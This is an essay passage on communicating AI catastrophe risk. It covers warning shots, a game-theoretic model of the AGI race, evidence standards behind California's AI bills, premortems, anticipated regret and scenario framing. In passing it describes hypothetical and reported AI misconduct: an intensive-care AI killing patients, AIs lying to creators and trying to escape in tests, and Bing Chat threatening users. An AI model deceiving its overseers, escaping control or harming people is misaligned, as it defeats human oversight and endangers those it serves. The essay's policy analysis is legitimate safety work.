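These forecasts were also only about progress, while the warning of extinction depends on a second claim, that very powerful AI would escape human control and kill people. Suppose a listener in 2025 gave a 20% chance that such AI would arrive within ten years, and a 10% chance that it would cause extinction if it did, which makes a 2% risk. If a series of such surprises persuades the listener to raise the first figure to 80%, the risk rises to 8%. Further evidence about the speed of progress could not raise it above 10%, because it would not change the second figure. To go higher, the listener would need evidence about whether people can control such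 systems, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a small piece of that evidence.

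## Whether AI precautions need a disaster first, and what advocates can do instead

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to adopt strict rules only after something much worse than the break-in at Hugging Face. They call such an event a "warning shot", a limited harm that reveals the danger of a much larger one. In the essay *Warning shots*, the writer describes feeling fine and keeping up an unhealthy habit until a routine blood test at work found high fat levels, then changing almost at once. The essay concludes that people tend not to act without a warning shot.

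The story is a better argument for testing AI systems than for expecting a disaster, because the test hurt nobody and a measurement changed the writer's behavior. Governments restricted CFCs in spray cans, and businesses repaired their computers before the year 2000, without a disaster to prompt them.

The essayist Gwern thinks the idea of a warning shot is circular in practice. People say they will take AI deception seriously once a system deceives someone without doing real harm. But when that happens, they can dismiss it because it did no real harm. If it had done real harm, they would call it a disaster rather than a warning shot.

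### What people would learn from an incident

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that people learn little from an incident they have no way to interpret. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that they would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest or settled on another explanation. This hypothetical case fits the experiments on hurricanes, in which the same near miss made people more or less cautious depending on how they understood it.

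People might also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and study. A survivable disaster would therefore probably come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used one to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

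Yudkowsky and Soares also note that COVID-19 did not lead to a global ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though researchers could not rule out a laboratory accident as its source. Their example of a strong response is the American reaction to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians might likewise use a small AI accident to ban superintelligence, but only if some of them already wanted the ban.

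*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that favors halting work on more powerful general AI, lists eight conditions for a warning shot to succeed. The event must be likely, and it must come early enough for governments to respond. It must be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further development, and advocates must have a policy ready.

Few of the incidents people usually imagine meet all these conditions. An epidemic caused with the help of AI would be vivid, but investigators might never trace it to a chatbot, since its developer may not have kept the conversations. An attack on essential services would be easier to notice. In 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems, and the company shut down its pipeline, leaving drivers in the southeastern United States lining up for gasoline. The essay calls the attack perhaps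 the most widely felt cyberattack in American history. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security field. Even after a severe attack, AI companies could argue that defenders need AI as much as attackers do.

The essay counts a warning shot as successful only if people turn against AI development itself, which is a demanding standard. If a government responded to an AI-assisted epidemic by stockpiling masks and vaccines, the response would be sensible but would count as a failure by this standard. The essay also does not test its eight conditions against a sample of past incidents, so they are best read as a list of things that can go wrong.

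Others who want strict rules think no disaster is necessary, because AI threatens politicians as well as everyone else. Politicians can wait for an oil spill before regulating oil tankers, since the spill is unlikely to kill them. These advocates argue that if leaders understood that AI might kill them, they would treat it as seriously as a possible war. The advocates cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognized before anyone had exploded one.

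The history supports the first half of that argument better than the second. Roosevelt took the danger of a German bomb seriously in 1939, but he responded by starting work on an American one. After the war, American and Soviet leaders both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but both built more weapons. Leaders who fear for their lives may still decide that getting the dangerous technology first is the safest choice.

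### Why a warning shot might not slow a race

A mathematical model in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how that decision could be rational. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the loser of the race gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival *D*. The expected results are:

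- for the leader, (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the follower, *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing. If each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the leader can expect to lose 10 and the follower 50. If each would lose 1,000, the leader can expect to lose 460 and the follower 500. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but in either case the leader still does better than the follower by 40. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rivals deploy despite an expected loss. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

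Tan concludes that a warning shot alone would change little, because it would raise *D*, which doesn't affect the choice. It might even speed up the race. Suppose each rival thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and the other's only 40%. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 points of harm, each rival expects 100 points less harm if it goes first. Some heads of AI companies have justified joining the race with similar reasoning.

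The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one rival holds back, the other will deploy at once and with the same risk. The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal if a rival who waits instead thinks there is only some chance that the other will deploy, and if nobody gains or loses anything when neither does. With a catastrophe that causes a loss of 100, going first is then better if that chance is above 20%. With a loss of 1,000, it is better only if the chance is above 92%. Tan contrasts the paper with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organization RAND, in which both sides can stably cooperate if the loss from disaster is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan says this is because their model describes the choice before a race begins, while the new one describes a race already under way.

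In Tan's equations, a warning shot could also deter the rivals by persuading them that their systems are less safe than they had thought, which changes *π* as well as *D*. If the chance of safety in the example falls from 50% to 5%, the prize would have to be worth 200 for going first to be better, but it is worth only 100. An AI that escaped its developers' control would be evidence of this kind. It would deter a rival who took it as a sign that its own system was unsafe too, but not one who blamed the other side's carelessness.

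Tan thinks a warning shot could also work if governments used it to change what the rivals stand to gain or lose. They could make a developer deposit a large sum in advance, which it would lose if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to eliminate the suicide region, which Tan admits nobody could pay, but a smaller one would still help. Governments could also make the winner share the prize. In the example, the advantage of going first disappears once the loser gets 40%. But both measures need an authority that the United States and China would obey, and the model does not cover how one would come about.

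### How much evidence a rule needs

If governments don't wait for a disaster, they have to decide what other evidence is enough. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to reduce catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

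Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of proof can prevent governments from getting the evidence they ask for. AI companies hold much of this evidence. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could be used against them in court.

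Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A substantive rule might ban a use of AI, while a process rule might require developers to register large models, assess the risks, report serious incidents or not retaliate against whistleblowers. Because process rules produce information, ignorance is a reason to adopt them, even though it can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. Casper and colleagues found that by February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of 15 process measures and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI safety.

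They also compare recent calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which paid for research that cast doubt on real dangers. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it is weak evidence about AI because tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change are all cases in which the alarm proved justified. People who asked for more evidence before the 1976 swine flu program were right to do so.

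Opponents of early rules have a serious case. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimates of how likely general AI is to cause a catastrophe are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. A strict rule based on such an estimate could delay useful medicines or protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford the lawyers. It could also address the wrong risk. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. Many rules still apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which Casper and colleagues concede can be a poor guide to danger.

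The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and they too favored a registry and incident reports. Casper and colleagues object that Bommasani's group did not say what regulators should do about either, and that five of the seventeen had undisclosed industry positions. Those interests are a reason to read the article more skeptically, but they don't make its argument wrong. As with the dams, an inexpensive inquiry can be worthwhile even when the probability of disaster is too low or too uncertain to justify an expensive remedy.

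California took this course, adopting process rules for AI without a disaster first, a year after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. After the veto, he commissioned a report from a group of academics co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the 2024 article. The report, published in June 2025, drew on the history of tobacco and energy companies, which had known more than the public about the harm they were doing, and recommended more disclosure, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. That September Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

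### Imagining that the disaster has already happened

Advocates can also try to give a future disaster some of the force of a past one. Günther Anders's Noah did this by mourning people who were still alive. Business schools teach a similar technique called the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why.

The usual evidence for the premortem is an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). Collins explains in *The premortem* that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the premortem, wrote that it improved people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30%, but the experiment did not assess whether the reasons were good. It is also unclear whether looking back helps, since one group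 imagined a certain event and the other an uncertain one.

In a later test that Collins describes, 178 students evaluated a plan for locking down a university during an influenza outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its disadvantages did. In another test, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams did a premortem and others brainstormed. After 45 minutes, the premortem teams had found more risks that expert judges considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that had surprised people in the real project the exercise was based on.

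In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The effect was large, at 0.81 standard deviations, but with so few students, the true effect could be much smaller.

The largest set of studies offers less evidence that imagining failure leads people to act. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports on three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved word puzzles. Those who imagined a bad result were less confident, especially compared with people who imagined a good one. But they were also more likely to blame the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and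 they did no more to improve their results.

A premortem is therefore a reasonable way to make the people in charge of a plan doubt it. An AI company could ask its staff to imagine that a model had escaped and to explain how. But Gandhi's results suggest the staff may blame a reckless competitor or a careless government, so whoever runs the exercise should also ask what the company itself did wrong and who will fix it.

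### Asking people what they would regret

Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel later for doing something or failing to do it. In principle, it could give people before a disaster some of the motivation that regret gave Einstein afterward. Health researchers have studied it mostly by asking people whether they would regret missing a vaccination or a screening test.

People who expect to regret skipping a precaution are usually more likely to intend to take it. *Encouraging COVID-19 vaccination by focusing on anticipated affect* reviewed nine surveys that each questioned people only once, and in eight of them, people who expected to regret not being vaccinated were more likely to intend to get the vaccine. *Anticipated Affect That Encourages or Discourages Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* found the same link in all five surveys of that type. But these surveys can't show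 that expected regret causes the intention, because someone who already wants a vaccine will expect to regret missing it.

Experiments that prompt people to think about regret have had mixed results. The COVID-19 review found one, in which the prompt had no significant effect on intentions to be vaccinated, while the papillomavirus review found two in which it strengthened intentions. In *The Effect of Anticipated Regret on Flu Vaccination Campaigns*, 55 people who received a regret prompt reported intentions to be vaccinated that were 0.45 standard deviations stronger than those of 55 people who did not. However, 12 people in the prompted group had been vaccinated the previous year, compared with 5 in the other group, so part of the difference may have existed before the prompt.

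An experiment on cervical screening by Sandberg and Conner shows how easily such results can mislead. *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening in Scotland (ARTICS)* describes how one group of women received only an invitation, another also received a questionnaire about their attitudes, and a third received the questionnaire with two added questions about regret. Among all the women who were sent a questionnaire, 26% attended whether or not it included the regret questions, compared with 21% of those who received only an invitation. Among women who returned the questionnaire, attendance was 65% with the regret questions and 44% without them. These higher figures can make the effect look huge, but women who return a questionnaire are probably also more likely to attend a screening.

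The Scottish researchers then tried the method on about 60,000 people who were due for bowel cancer screening. Test kits were returned by 57.4% of those who received questions about regret and 57.3% of those who received no questionnaire. *Testicular self‐examination* reports that a regret prompt about organ donation even lowered people's intentions, and mentions resistance to pressure as a possible reason. People warned that they will regret something may likewise react to the pressure instead of the danger.

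People in these health experiments could also do what the prompt suggested, by going to a clinic or returning a kit. Few people can do anything comparable about AI. If regret prompts are useful at all in the AI debate, they are more likely to work on a legislator with a vote next week or an engineer deciding whether to report a fault than on the general public.

### Longer periods and detailed stories

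A yearly risk of 1% sounds negligible to many people until it is expressed as the equivalent risk of 26% over thirty years. In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this effect with seat belts. The chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, but over fifty years of driving it was about 1 in 100. When students read the risk for a single trip, 10% said they would use seat belts more. When they read the lifetime risk, 39% said so. The study measured only what students said they would do, not whether they used seat belts more afterward.

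Changing the period is honest when the risk stays about the same from year to year, as it roughly does for floods and car trips. It is harder to justify for AI, because nobody knows whether the risk is spread evenly. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years would average a little over 1% a year, but most of the risk might be concentrated in a year or two around the arrival of very powerful systems, and fall afterwards. An advocate should give the period that the forecast was made for and not multiply a one-year guess by thirty.

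Adding detail is riskier, because it can make a story more believable while making it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. The average estimate was 0.14%. Other forecasters estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations, and their average was 0.47%. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, but the invasion gave a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

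Detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe carry the same danger. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows imaginary AI companies and governments almost month by month, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a fictional account of an AI that escapes and destroys humanity. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 33% chance, but a reader absorbed in the story may put it much higher. Readers also commonly make the opposite mistake, dismissing the general risk because one step is implausible, even though a catastrophe could happen in many other ways.

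Large sales do not show that a scenario changed anyone's mind, since many buyers may already have agreed with it. The Harvard survey tested a talk based on the book, not the story itself. A fair trial would give some readers the scenario, others a plain list of the same arguments, and others an unrelated text. A month later, it would ask all of them how likely they thought a disaster was and what they had done about it. Until scenarios pass such a trial, advocates should treat them as a way to explain how a disaster could happen, and state separately how likely they think it is.

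### Practical advice for advocates

In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment on icy roads, people were more willing to follow advice that came with a probability, which is a good reason for advocates to state one. If 2036 arrives safely, an advocate who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by then also won't have said anything false, while one who said that catastrophe was coming will look like Paul Ehrlich. But the road forecasts came with a record of past nights, and there is no such record behind estimates of extinction. Advocates should say that their estimates are judgments and explain what they are based on, or the estimates will resemble Arthur Compton's figure of three in a million, which seems to have had no basis.

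Putting a date on a warning helps only if the advocate also says what would count against the warning before then. The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence, because the danger may still lie ahead or a precaution may have worked. An advocate could instead promise to lower their estimate of the risk if, for example, independent testers became able to detect reliably when a model is deceiving them. An advocate could also get a skeptical official to write down beforehand which incident would change the official's mind, which would make it harder for either of them to reinterpret the incident afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares recall people saying around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and If Anyone Builds It describes the response as a shrug.

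Advocates should also disclose what they stand to gain. Listeners discount a message that self-interest would explain, and they react worse when they discover the interest themselves, as the dispute over the 2024 article on evidence suggests. This applies to campaigners as well as companies, because a nonprofit may raise money by warning of extinction, and a former employee may be promoting a book. A speaker who has given up a job or money should mention it briefly, then focus on the argument. In the Lynas experiment, the longer account of his conversion didn't make the arguments seem any stronger than the short one did.

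The most useful preparation for an incident is probably a specific measure that a government could adopt the following week. John Kingdon's account of policy windows, the ozone negotiations and Tan's model all suggest that a shock does little unless somebody has a remedy ready. "Regulate AI" is too vague to pass, but a bill could go to a committee at once if it named the agency, the models it covers, the test they must pass and the penalty for skipping it. Some measures should come before an incident, because governments will need a way to find out what happened. For example, companies could be required to keep records of what their systems did. Without those records, investigators may be unable to show that AI caused an epidemic or a power failure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) presents a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting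 them to policymakers. Such a system would be useful even without a dramatic incident.

Comparisons with Hiroshima need particular care, because listeners who know the history will notice errors. Einstein did not build the bomb; he regretted encouraging the government to work on one. The Franck Report is a closer parallel to today's warnings, since the scientists who wrote it had worked on the technology and asked their own side to hold back. Unlike most AI researchers, though, they had to stay silent in public. Hiroshima also did not bring strict international control of nuclear weapons, so an AI disaster might not bring it for AI.
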